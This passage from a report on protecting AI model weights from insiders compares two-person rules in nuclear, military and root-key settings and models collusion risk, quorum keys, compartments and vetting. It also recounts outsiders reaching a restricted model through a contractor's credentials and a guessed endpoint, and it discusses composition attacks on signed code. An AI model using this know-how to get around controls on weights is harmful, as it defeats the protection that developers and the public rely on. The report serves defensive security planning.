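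The dispute is partly about how to check compliance. An inspector can count ten responders but needs realistic exercises to judge whether seven would be enough. The same proposal would halve the required tactical drills to two a year and have each member of a shift join a full mock attack once every three years instead of annually. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already voted in April 2026 to run security inspections with about half the previous resources. A performance standard is more flexible than a fixed number, but its value depends on the quality of the testing. AI developers have far less experience with such testing than nuclear plants do, which is a reason for them to start with fixed minimums.

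### Pairs in charge of nuclear weapons

The US military designates the space around a nuclear weapon a *no-lone zone*, where at least two authorised people must stay within sight of each other. Each must know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorised step, as the definition of two-person integrity also requires.

Two officers share each shift at an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, and the equipment enforces part of the two-person rule. To launch, both officers have to turn keys at almost the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another centre normally has to do the same, so two corrupt officers in one centre could not launch by themselves.

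The keys do not keep both officers alert for the rest of a 24-hour shift. One may sleep while the other watches, as long as the blast door stays shut. In 2013 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had twice that year caught crews leaving the door open while an officer slept. Both times the centre had its required two officers, but only one was awake to respond if an intruder came through the open door.

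### The facilities that hold the internet's root key

The domain name system converts names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Computers check that these addresses are genuine using a chain of digital signatures that starts with the *root signing key*. A thief could use this key to help pass off false addresses as real ones. Two guarded facilities, one in California and one in Virginia, hold the key offline. About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of them to use the key in a scripted, filmed session called a *key ceremony*.

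The *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) of Public Technical Identifiers, which operates the key, divides the work among several trusted roles. In a ceremony, an administrator carries out the script, and an internal witness follows and records each step. Safe security controllers open the safes. Crypto officers, who are volunteers from the wider internet community, control access to the cards that activate the signing device, and several of them must take part. The roles are useful because each holds something the others lack. Two people with identical powers are a weaker check, since either may be able to do the whole job while the other isn't watching.

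The policy names two-person integrity, *dual control* and *dual occupancy* as core protections. Dual control splits a task so that neither person can finish it alone. Dual occupancy means a room is either empty or has at least two authorised people in it. Public Technical Identifiers says all three depend on honest staff, and it repeats background checks at least every five years. Contractors who have not passed the checks may enter only if trusted staff escort and directly supervise them throughout.

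In April 2020, pandemic travel restrictions kept crypto officers away from a ceremony that required their presence. Some sent the keys to their safe-deposit boxes ahead and followed the session remotely. The team produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three so that it could skip later gatherings. This exception gave the staff on site more power, but the operator announced it in advance and broadcast the session, which made abuse easier for outsiders to spot than if the exception had been improvised.

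A weight enclave could use the same division of roles, but dual occupancy would cost far more there. The root-key rooms are empty for most of the year, while an enclave runs all the time and its machines can break at any hour.

### What the SL5 draft would require

The SL5 draft puts all the hardware of its high-security network, and every place where staff can access it, in hardened areas called *Red Zones*. Only people with the highest of its five internal clearance levels could enter unescorted, and Thiergart and colleagues add that "two authorized individuals must be present at all times". Everyone else, including vendors and staff one level down, would need a continuous escort with the top clearance, and the developer would log all their activities.

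Version 0.1 does not make clear whether "at all times" means that the room may never be empty or only that nobody may be inside alone. The draft's label for the rule, two-person integrity, and its provision for unoccupied rooms both suggest the second reading. The draft also leaves open whether one escort is enough for one visiting technician or whether two custodians must attend every repair. The answers also affect researchers at their desks, because Red Zones can include offices in a city far from the data centre.

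The draft takes its alarm response times from the rules for rooms in which US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Guards would have to respond within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open and within 15 if it is in an approved safe. Thiergart and colleagues do not explain how this distinction applies to a model. A model in use has to stay loaded in the machines and cannot be locked in a safe like a drive, so the 5-minute limit seems the better fit for an enclave.

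The difference matters because copying can be fast. A portable drive that writes 2 gigabytes a second could take 600 gigabytes in 5 minutes and 1.8 terabytes in 15, about 90 per cent of the illustrative model. If the thief had already compressed the model 16-fold, copying it would take only about a minute. Neither response would arrive in time to stop that, so the guards would have to catch him before he left. Locks, cages and disabled ports can give them time by delaying him after the alarm sounds.

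A door alarm won't sound for a custodian who is authorized to be there, and a motion sensor is useless while people are at work. If a custodian tries to steal something during a shift, the site may depend on the colleague beside her to call the guards, so that colleague needs an alarm button within reach.

The rules compare as follows. The SL5 rule is the only one that is still a proposal.

| Post | Minimum presence | Main purpose | Status |
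|---|---|---|---|
| Control room of a US plant with one running reactor | Two senior operators and two operators per shift on site | Competent response | In force |
| US plant's alarm stations | One operator in each of two stations | Constant watch, with each operator checking the other | In force |
| US plant's vital areas | No minimum on ordinary days; pairs after a credible threat | Preventing lone action under threat | In force |
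| US missile launch centre | Two officers | Preventing a lone launch | In force |
| Root-key secure rooms | Two trusted people whenever occupied | Preventing lone access | In force |
| Red Zone | Two people with top clearance | Preventing lone access | Proposed |

### How many people one post needs

A week has 168 hours. If an employee works 40 hours a week and is available for 85 per cent of them after holidays, illness and training, she covers 34. One post that the operator mans around the clock therefore needs

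168 ÷ (40 × 0.85) ≈ 4.9,

or about five people. A two-person post needs 9.9, or about ten. The same sum gives about 20 licensed operators for a crew of four and about 50 guards for ten armed responders.

These totals leave little slack. A 15-minute overlap at each of three daily handovers adds 5.25 hours a week, which raises the requirement for one post to 5.1 people. Five employees could then cover it only with overtime. Meetings and investigations would add more hours.

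Ten people also cannot guarantee that two turn up for every shift. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of missing a shift without warning. The chance that at least one of a pair is missing is then about 4 per cent (1 − 0.98²), or about 43 of the year's 1,095 eight-hour shifts. An equally reliable third person on standby reduces the number of short-handed shifts to between one and two a year. The standby can do other work nearby but needs the same clearance as the people he replaces.

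At the illustrative site, keeping two people in a single room at all times would take up the working time of a fifth of the 50 custodians. If outside technicians worked in the enclave for 60 hours a week, providing one escort would take another 60 ÷ 34 ≈ 1.8 people. An operator could save most of this labour by locking the enclave and letting pairs in only when they had a task to do, provided it monitored the machines from outside.

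### The chance that two corrupt custodians share a shift

Two-person integrity fails if both people are corrupt. Fifty custodians can form 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 different pairs. If two of the 50 are corrupt and the operator draws a pair at random for each of three shifts a day, the chance that they share at least one shift in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/1,225)¹⁰⁹⁵ ≈ 59 per cent.

With three corrupt custodians, there are three dangerous pairs and the chance rises to about 93 per cent. A single shared shift isn't enough for a theft, because the two must also know about each other and be ready to act. Two people working for rival states might mistake each other for loyal colleagues, but an attacker who recruited both could introduce them.

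NIST's guidance on dual authorisation, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in their draft, suggests rotating duties to reduce the risk of collusion. But if two of the 50 custodians are already corrupt, rotation will eventually pair them. If the operator instead divided the custodians at random into 25 permanent pairs, the corrupt two would have only a 1 in 49 chance of being partners.

| Roster | Chance that the two share a shift within a year |
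|---|---|
| Random pairs from all 50 | 59 per cent |
| One person from each of two fixed groups of 25 | 42 per cent |
| Permanent partners, assigned at random | 2 per cent, but then they share every shift |
| Free swapping of shifts | Close to certain if they know about each other |

Permanent partners have drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. A corrupt custodian who works beside the same person for a year has time to befriend her, learn when her attention drifts and perhaps recruit her. Partners who trust each other also stop checking each other. Rotation interrupts this process and lets new people observe each person's habits. It works best when staff learn their partner's name only shortly before the shift, so that they cannot plan around the pairing.

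A ban on private shift swaps probably matters more than the choice between these systems, because without it two conspirators can arrange to work together. Scheduling also becomes a sensitive job, since the scheduler can put any two people in the same room. Someone else should approve the scheduler's changes and compare the published roster with the door records.

The two fixed groups help because conspirators in the same group never work a shift together. They help more if the groups follow a real difference between custodians, such as which manager they report to. An attacker who recruits two people through the same friendship or workplace is then more likely to get two from the same group.

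A roster can't make a corrupt person honest or stop two conspirators from acting separately, for instance if one hides a drive on Monday and the other collects it on Friday. Requiring three people would stop a corrupt pair from controlling a shift, but it would raise the number of staff needed for the post from ten to about fifteen. A cheaper third check is a remote observer who watches the room by camera and can lock its doors, much as nuclear alarm stations check each other.

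### Staffed posts that failed

In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep in the room where they waited to respond to an attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already received a warning in March and passed it to the plant's owner, Exelon, which found no evidence to support it. A proper investigation began only after a television station presented the footage in September. Exelon ended its contract with the security company, and in 2009 the regulator proposed a fine of $65,000.

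People had slept on duty there before. In March 1987 the regulator ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping during their shifts. A head count would not have detected either problem, because the sleeping staff were at their posts. They were also not independent of one another. Once several colleagues accept sleeping on quiet nights, anyone added to the shift may sleep too.

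On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of a building that stores highly enriched uranium. Sensors detected them, and the guards were awake but used to false alarms. A camera that could have shown the intruders had been broken for months. An officer inside heard them hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance work, according to the Energy Department's inspector general. More guards might have made the same mistake. Working cameras and fewer false alarms would have given them a better chance of recognizing the intrusion.

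The missile crews' failure concerned qualifications. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests. By the end of the month it had implicated 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers, either for cheating or for knowing about the cheating without reporting it. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but officers believed they needed perfect scores for promotion.

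The case is worrying because two-person integrity relies on people to report each other, and many of these officers said nothing about misconduct they knew of. It doesn't show that they were incompetent or would have helped with an unauthorised launch. An operator should therefore test whether custodians report each other. It could have a trusted employee break a minor rule in front of a partner and see whether the partner reports it, as long as staff know that such tests happen and that an honest report will not count against them.

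An inattentive custodian can be as dangerous as a corrupt one. Under the random roster, each of the 50 custodians would work about 44 shifts a year. If, in 1 per cent of shifts, a corrupt custodian's partner were asleep or distracted for long enough to let her copy a file, she would have a 1 − 0.99⁴⁴ ≈ 36 per cent chance of at least one such opportunity in a year, without an accomplice.

### Sagan's case against adding guards

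In a 2004 paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the Stanford University political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra guards can make a nuclear site less secure. Many people had called for more guards at these sites after the attacks of September 2001. Engineers add backup parts because independent parts rarely fail together. Similarly, if one guard misses an intruder 10 per cent of the time, three independent guards would all miss him 0.1 per cent of the time. Sagan argued that this calculation doesn't hold for real guards because people don't fail independently.

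His most direct argument is that every added guard is another potential insider. In 1984, two of Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her. Guards may also do less when they think someone else is keeping watch. Managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

Invented numbers show how the balance can tip. Suppose outsiders attack once in a year, each guard independently has a 10 per cent chance of missing them, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a traitor who can defeat the site's defences alone. With n guards, the chance of a loss is roughly

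0.1ⁿ + 0.001 × n.

The total is about 10 per cent with one guard, 1.2 per cent with two and 0.4 per cent with three. It then rises, reaching about 1 per cent with ten. The best number of guards depends on the assumptions. If traitors were ten times rarer, a fourth guard would lower the total further.

This argument applies only partly to two-person integrity, because the added person does not gain the power to act alone. If each custodian has a 0.1 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the other, a pair has a one-in-a-million chance that both are. The second person reduces the risk as long as neither can complete the theft while the other is paying attention. Sagan's objection applies fully to people who can do damage without anyone's agreement, such as a guard with a master key.

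His point about responsibility is harder to answer. Two people can each assume that the other has checked the seal. The usual remedy is to give them different jobs, as at a key ceremony, and have each sign for a specific check. But the two can also corrupt each other. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Weisel and Shalvi had pairs of people roll dice in turn and paid both members if they reported the same number. When both were rewarded equally, pairs reported a match about 80 per cent of the time, compared with the 17 per cent or so expected from honest reporting. The participants were strangers playing for small stakes in a laboratory, so the result cannot give a rate for custodians. It suggests, though, that an operator should never pay or punish both members of a pair for the same result, such as a shift without reported incidents.

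The operator can also add guards without giving more people access to the weights. Guards at the illustrative site could patrol the fence and answer alarms without carrying a key to the enclave. They would still need a way in to meet a 5-minute limit, so an alarm operator could unlock the door for them, and two guards could enter together while the cameras recorded. A dishonest guard could set off a false alarm to get in, so someone should review the recording after every alarm.

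## Restricting who can enter, approve and read

An attacker could recruit, threaten or fool anyone who can reach the model weights. A roster only determines which custodians work together. Access restrictions determine how many custodians there are and what each can do alone, by limiting who may pass a door, whose approval a command needs and which files a person can open.

### Why the number of people matters

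Suppose n people have sole access to the weights, so that any one of them could copy the weights without help. If each has an independent chance q of compromise in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

At an illustrative q of 0.1 per cent, this comes to 63 per cent for 1,000 people and 4.9 per cent for 50. Nobody knows the true value of q, but the case for a short list doesn't depend on it. As long as the result is small, it is close to n × q, so halving the list roughly halves the risk.

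The operator can go further by requiring two people for every dangerous action. An attacker then needs at least two compromised custodians, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹,

or about 0.12 per cent for the 50. For 1,000 people it is still 26 per cent. A two-person requirement on a very long list therefore leaves more risk than sole access on a short one.

These figures assume that custodians are corrupted independently of one another, but a competent recruiter will try to use the first custodian he wins over to reach others. He can ask her which colleagues have debts, or have her introduce him. If every first recruit had a 10 per cent chance of bringing in a second, the yearly chance of a corrupt pair among the 50 would rise from 0.12 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. A recruiter might also gain two custodians at once by threatening a married couple who both work at the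 site.

Staffing needs limit how far an operator can cut the list. A two-person post that runs day and night needs about ten people, so a site with three such posts needs at least about 30. The official list can also omit people who may have sole access in practice, such as a locksmith with a master key, an administrator who can add names to the list, or a cloud company's engineer who services the machines. Any of them who do have sole access should be counted in n.

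### A custodian's way to the weights

The SL5 draft proposes combining several access restrictions. Suppose the illustrative site adopted them, and a custodian came in to fix a fault in the program that runs the model.

Thiergart and colleagues would ban wireless devices from the Red Zone, along with cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment, so staff would leave their phones and smartwatches outside. Every machine inside would connect by cable. The ban removes the easiest ways to photograph a screen or send out a file, but someone has to enforce it with searches, because a radio detector won't find a recorder that transmits nothing. Read literally, the ban also covers the security cameras that a remote observer would need to watch a pair at work. Thiergart and colleagues don't say whether wired security cameras would be exempt.

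Next she would enter a vestibule with two interlocking doors, the second of which stays locked until the first has closed behind her. Sensors check that nobody has slipped in with her, and she has to prove her identity in more than one way. The draft puts these vestibules at every entrance and exit of a Red Zone, partly to stop people from sharing credentials. They would prevent what prosecutors described in Ding's case, where an intern scanned Ding's badge, but only if one of the proofs is something like a fingerprint, because she could lend a colleague both a badge and a code.

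Anyone without the top clearance, such as a pump technician, would need an escort. How many such visitors get near the weights depends on whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own rack, which the draft doesn't specify. If the enclave is a rack in a shared room, everyone who services the neighbouring racks comes within arm's reach of it.

She could not copy or move the weights from the terminal alone. The draft requires dual authorisation for operations on weights, meaning two people must approve them, at least one of whom is a custodian. The developer would choose which other commands the rule covers. Dual authorisation complements the rule that two people must be present in the room. The second approver can be in another building, so the command stays blocked without their approval even if the colleague beside her is asleep.

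A two-person approval system should show the second person the exact command and apply the approval to that command alone, so that the requester can't alter it afterwards. Changes to the two-person rule also need two approvals, because an administrator who can switch it off or appoint the approvers still has sole access. An approver with other work will soon stop reading requests if there are too many. Reading 200 a day at two minutes each would take nearly seven hours. NIST advises operators to consider the risk of dual authorisation where public safety requires an immediate response. Operators could let one person shut a system down but require two to restart it, accepting that a lone saboteur could cause an outage.

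The custodian also couldn't type her fix into the enclave. The draft bans interactive coding there, in which a person writes a line of code and runs it at once, because nobody else could check the line before it ran. She would write the fix outside and send it through the testing and signing that all enclave code needs. The AI chips would check signatures themselves, so an attacker who controlled the computer around a chip still couldn't make it run unsigned code.

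A program with a valid signature can still do harm. Thiergart and colleagues warn of *composition attacks*, in which an attacker smuggles data out by combining operations that are each permitted. They suggest that the chip could check that operations run in an approved order, or run only larger blocks of code that someone has verified as a whole, but they list the feasibility of both defences as an open question. They also note that the security claims for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks, so the signature check offers less protection against someone who can open the machine.

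### Keys that need several holders

The signing key becomes almost as valuable as the weights, since whoever holds it can get any program into the enclave. The operator can avoid trusting one person with it by using a *quorum key*, which works only when at least k of its n holders take part. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a key like this in 1979.

Suppose the secret is the number 4, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The operator picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 4, such as y = 4 + 3x, and gives each custodian one of the points (1, 7), (2, 10) and (3, 13). Two points determine a line, so the first and third custodians can calculate its slope, (13 − 7) ÷ (3 − 1) = 3, and then where it crosses the axis, 7 − 3 = 4. A custodian with only one point learns nothing useful, because a line through that point could cross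 the axis anywhere. To require three custodians, the operator uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which fewer shares than required reveal nothing about the secret.

The choice of k and n balances the risk of theft against the risk of lockout. In the table, each holder is assumed to be away on 10 per cent of days, independently of the others.

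| Rule | Holders an attacker must win over | Absences that block the key | Chance the key is unavailable on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 per cent |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 19 per cent |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 per cent |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 per cent |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 41 per cent |

Requiring all five holders to take part protects best against theft, but it also makes sabotage easiest, because any one holder can block every use by refusing or by losing her share. The facilities that hold the internet's root key compromise by requiring only three of seven crypto officers to activate the signing device.

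If the holders combine their shares on one computer, the whole key exists there for a moment, and anyone who controls that computer can copy it. *Threshold cryptography* removes this weakness because each holder's device produces only part of a signature, and the key never exists in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include it in the third of their five levels, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Cryptography doesn't help if one manager can order all the holders to take part, so they should come from different parts of the organisation.

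### Compartments and temporary access

An approval rule can stop an action, but it can't make someone forget a secret she has already read. Operators therefore divide sensitive material into *compartments*, each with its own list of people who need it for their work. This is the need-to-know principle that intelligence agencies use.

Suppose 200 researchers share eight valuable secrets. If everyone can read everything, each secret has 200 possible leakers and, at a q of 0.1 per cent, an 18 per cent chance of leaking each year. If each researcher knows only one secret, each secret has 25 possible leakers and the chance drops to 2.5 per cent. The chance that one or more of the 200 turns out to be corrupt is still 18 per cent, but that person can now give away only one secret instead of eight. The gain shrinks as people accumulate permissions. If each researcher belongs to three compartments,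 each secret has 75 possible leakers and a 7.2 per cent chance of leaking.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments their central principle for protecting research, with stricter rules at each level. At their second level, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. At the third, the company gives each compartment a name, a confidentiality agreement and an access list that its computers enforce, and it monitors information that moves between compartments. At the fourth, each compartment has separate encryption, and the core of the operating system prevents even a privileged user in one compartment from reading files in another. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this last rule is hard to apply to AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several fields.

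A coding assistant that can search a company's entire codebase may bypass these restrictions by answering a question with material from a compartment the user cannot enter. The access list would still look correct, because nobody gave the user permission to open the file. To prevent this, the company has to run the assistant with the current user's permissions instead of the assistant's own. At their fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also forbid code assistants that run outside the company's own systems.

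Time limits also shrink the list. Under *just-in-time access*, a custodian has no standing permission. She requests access for a particular job, someone approves the request, and the permission expires after a few hours. If each of the 50 custodians needs access for four hours a week, on average only 50 × 4 ÷ 168 ≈ 1.2 of them have it at any moment, so a custodian's stolen credentials will usually give a thief no access.

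A corrupt custodian loses much less, because she can wait for a real job or invent one. Each request therefore has to cite a fault or task that someone else has recorded, and the permission should cover only the systems involved. The head-count formula still includes people who can get access on request, unless the approver is likely to refuse a false request.

### The NSA after Snowden

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to make several of these changes at once after Edward Snowden, a system administrator working for one of its contractors, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents in 2013. The first stories appeared that June. Snowden had worked at an NSA site in Hawaii, first for Dell and then for the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. System administrators maintain computers for other people, so they often have permission to open and move files that they have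 no need to read.

The *New York Times* later reported that Snowden had used ordinary web-crawling software, which follows links and copies pages automatically, to gather documents from the agency's internal network. According to an NSA memo from February 2014, a civilian colleague typed his own password into Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, and Snowden captured it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking his colleagues. The number of documents he took is also disputed. A House of Representatives committee put it at about 1.5 million, but officials had trouble telling which files he had taken and which he had only opened.

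Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told Congress on 18 June 2013 that the agency was working on a two-person rule for system administrators. It had about 1,000 administrators, most of them contractors. In August he told a conference in New York that the NSA was cutting their number by about 90 per cent and automating much of their work. With the illustrative q of 0.1 per cent, cutting the number of people with sole access from 1,000 to 100 would reduce the yearly chance of at least one compromise from 63 to 9.5 per cent.

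News reports often cite these statements as if they described what happened. The best public evidence of what the NSA completed is an August 2016 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general, which the *New York Times* obtained in redacted form in 2017. The NSA had drawn up 40 security initiatives under the name Secure the Net, and the auditors examined seven that dealt with privileged access.

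| Measure | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Introduced, but staff did not consistently lock server racks, and there was no guidance on managing the keys |
| Two-stage login for system administrators | Introduced, but not extended to all other high-risk users |
| A plan for a new way of administering systems | Completed at least in part |
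| A count of system administrators | Completed at least in part |
| Fewer users with privileged access | Not effectively achieved |
| Fewer people authorised to transfer data between systems | Not effectively achieved |
| Technology to oversee what privileged users do | Not fully in place |

The audit shows that three years after the leak, the NSA had done better at controlling doors and logins than at reducing the number of people with privileged access. It does not settle whether the agency cut its system administrators by 90 per cent, because privileged users are a wider group and the public version omits the numbers. According to the auditors, the agency had no reliable starting figure for privileged users because it had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet that became corrupted. A developer that does not know how many people have sole access to its weights today would likewise struggle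 to prove a reduction.

A two-person rule for machine rooms also doesn't cover people who work elsewhere. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another Booz Allen contractor, who had been taking classified material home for about 20 years, including the three years since Snowden's disclosures. He later pleaded guilty and received a nine-year sentence. The reforms were aimed mainly at administrators and bulk transfers, so his case doesn't prove that they failed at what they were meant to do.

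### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws without human help. The company withheld it from general release because of its offensive cyber capabilities, according to The Next Web. Selected organisations could use it under a programme called Project Glasswing. Members of a small private online forum gained access to the model the same day.

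Bloomberg first reported the story on 21 April, based on a person familiar with the matter, screenshots and a live demonstration. SiliconANGLE (2026) summarises its account. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic. It also had to find out where the model was. It guessed the location from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from the AI-training start-up Mercor, according to Fortune (2026). The group had reportedly used the model regularly since gaining access, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published.

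Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the incident as a reported breach of Anthropic's systems, which goes further than the company's account. Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone took the weights. The group could send the model questions and receive answers, which is serious for a model with dangerous skills but does not give anyone a copy of the weights.

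The contractor's employee was an insider even though he did not work for Anthropic. His login seems to have opened a model he had no right to share, and the only remaining obstacle was an address that outsiders could guess. People choose addresses by habit, so anyone who has seen a few can guess others. Access would have been more secure if each person at the contractor had a login key tied to a particular device and permission to use only the models assigned to him. The public reports do not establish which of these measures was missing.

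According to the published account, the group had access for two weeks before the story appeared, and Anthropic's statement refers to a report, not an alarm of its own. The company may have known more than it said. Still, the case illustrates how a carefully chosen list of organisations can obscure how many people have access. If 40 outside organisations each gave 25 employees access, n would be 1,000.

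An air-gapped facility would have closed this route, because nobody could have reached the model from a private computer. The contractor's firm would still have had to send evaluators into the building, and each would have had to be escorted or appointed as a custodian.

### What AI developers say they do

Developers' public statements show what they have promised or claim to have done, but outsiders can rarely check them. The broadest shared guidance comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices draws on member companies' publications and on discussions with their security experts. It recommends *least privilege*, which means giving people and programs only the access their work requires. It also recommends dividing tasks so that no single individual or team can carry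 out operations that broadly affect a system, and having at least two privileged administrators cooperate on security-critical tasks.

The Frontier Model Forum's advice resembles the SL5 draft in principle but is much looser. It sets no limit on the number of administrators and doesn't list the critical tasks, and the Forum says it may not suit every company. A developer could follow the advice by requiring any two of 1,000 administrators to cooperate, which still leaves the illustrative risk at 26 per cent.

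Anthropic has published more detail than most. When it first applied its ASL-3 security standard, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment on dangerous capabilities, the standard aimed to protect weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees. But version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect about a week before the launch, excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access to them.

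Anthropic therefore promised strong protection only against employees who could not ordinarily reach the weights. At the illustrative site, all 50 custodians would fall outside the commitment. Two-party authorisation is aimed specifically at people with such access, but Anthropic did not claim that its controls were strong enough to stop them.

The definition was also unclear about cloud companies' staff. Anthropic runs its models partly in data centres that belong to these companies, whose staff can physically reach machines that process weights. They could be read as insiders, whom the policy excluded, or as employees of a third party, who were within its scope. Cloud companies answer that being able to reach a machine is different from being able to read its data, and Amazon says that its Nitro servers give its own staff no means of reading customers' data. That is a good defence against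 an administrator at a keyboard, but a weaker one against a team with tools and unlimited time at the rack, the kind of physical attack that chip makers exclude from their security claims.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 relies on Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them, and on a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements. Semafor reported that the company also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Readers now depend more on what the company reports afterwards, because the old policy stated in advance which attackers its security had to withstand.

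*Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes a system that lets only approved programs run, a measure RAND associates with SL4. The report also describes limits on outgoing data, which Anthropic enforces in the network, whereas RAND's SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. The commentary puts frontier developers' security at roughly SL3 and says that the roadmap shows a gap between Anthropic's current security and the level it wants to reach within about a year.

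OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, requires additional security during development for models that reach, or that OpenAI expects to reach, its highest danger level, "Critical", whether or not the company plans to release them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* objects that the details are vague or missing. The *Financial Times* gave more concrete information in July 2025, when it reported that OpenAI had restricted some projects to staff it had briefed on them, kept some technology on offline computers and put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mostly refers to RAND's levels, recommending between SL2 and SL4 depending on the capability.

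*Closing the AI Security Gap* also argues that companies should restrict some internal models more tightly than the ones they sell. Developers keep some versions without safety training for testing, and deliberately train others to misbehave for research. A thief would not need to remove safeguards from these models. The commentary recommends that companies list every internal model, assess what someone could do with it and set access rules accordingly. Otherwise, a researcher's experimental copy might have weaker protection than the product it came from because nobody meant to release it.

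The head-count formula requires the number of people at each company who could copy the weights without help, but none of these documents gives that number.

### What people take away in their heads

All of these restrictions protect model weights better than research ideas, which staff can carry out in their heads. A July 2026 study of this problem by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a May 2025 workshop and follow-up interviews, in which 20 experts took part. The study lists 44 attack vectors, including six added specifically for ideas, such as approaching former employees, drawing out information in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

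The cap on outgoing data delays a copy of a model far more than a description of a training method. At 10 kilobits per second, a heavily compressed copy of the illustrative model would take 185 days to send. A 200-word description of a new training method takes up about 1,200 bytes, or 9,600 bits, and would take about a second. A researcher could say it aloud in less than a minute and a half.

How hard an idea is to protect depends largely on its size, how many people need it, where it is recorded and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to defend. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to memorize, but a simple insight that changes the whole field may be easy to remember. More people also tend to need an idea once it works, because engineers have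 to build it into the company's systems. Someone who steals the weights may be able to work out some of the methods behind them, so a company protecting its ideas has to protect its weights as well.

The experts rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs with $1,000, including exposed passwords and the risks from former employees. These ratings combine yes-or-no judgements from a small group and don't measure how often such leaks happen. The experts widely agreed that compartments and personnel security are essential, but they disagreed about costly physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Those from conventional cybersecurity tended to question the value of these measures, while those from intelligence agencies mostly thought them necessary against states.

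At the highest level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would confine work on the most valuable ideas to approved places, forbid remote work on them, restrict researchers' travel and possibly provide living quarters on site. These measures give researchers fewer chances to make a careless remark or meet a recruiter. But an employee who resigns still takes what she knows with her, even though the company cancels her badge and accounts.

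Many ideas lose their value quickly, because another laboratory may make the same discovery or a better method may replace it. If an idea gives its owner an advantage for six months, restrictions that delay a leak by five months protect most of that advantage. For the few ideas that stay valuable for years, restricting access is effective before a researcher learns the idea. In the example of eight secrets, a departing researcher who belonged to one compartment takes one secret to her next employer, instead of the eight she would take if she had read everything.

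## Vetting and monitoring the people who remain

The operator still has to trust the people on the access list, however short it is. *Vetting* means checking someone's history, finances and outside ties before giving them access, and *monitoring* means watching how they use it. At the illustrative site, the operator would have to do both for all 50 custodians and decide who may revoke a custodian's access.

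### The SL5 draft's sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers assign every job one of five *sensitivity levels* (SenL), based on its access to protected models and critical security systems. The levels range from SenL-1, for baseline corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians. The US government uses three levels for national security posts, based on the damage the holder could do, according to OPM's *Position Designation System*.

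| Level | Vetting | Obligations added | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and 2 | Background disclosure | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring | Periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Background disclosure | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | Stricter than at SenL-2 |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Notice of travel, acknowledgement of dual authorisation | Stricter again |
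| SenL-5 | Disclosure, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Custodian protocols, restrictions after employment | Intensive monitoring of work in compartmented systems |

Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on Standard Form 86, which asks applicants for a government security clearance about past addresses and jobs, relatives abroad, debts, drug use and criminal record. A developer could ask similar questions but could check the answers only against sources open to a private company. An applicant who lied to the company would mostly risk losing the job, whereas lying on an SF-86 is a federal crime.

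Interviews can reveal things that aren't in any database, such as a sudden change in someone's spending. They are less useful against a foreign intelligence service that has prepared both its candidate and her referees.

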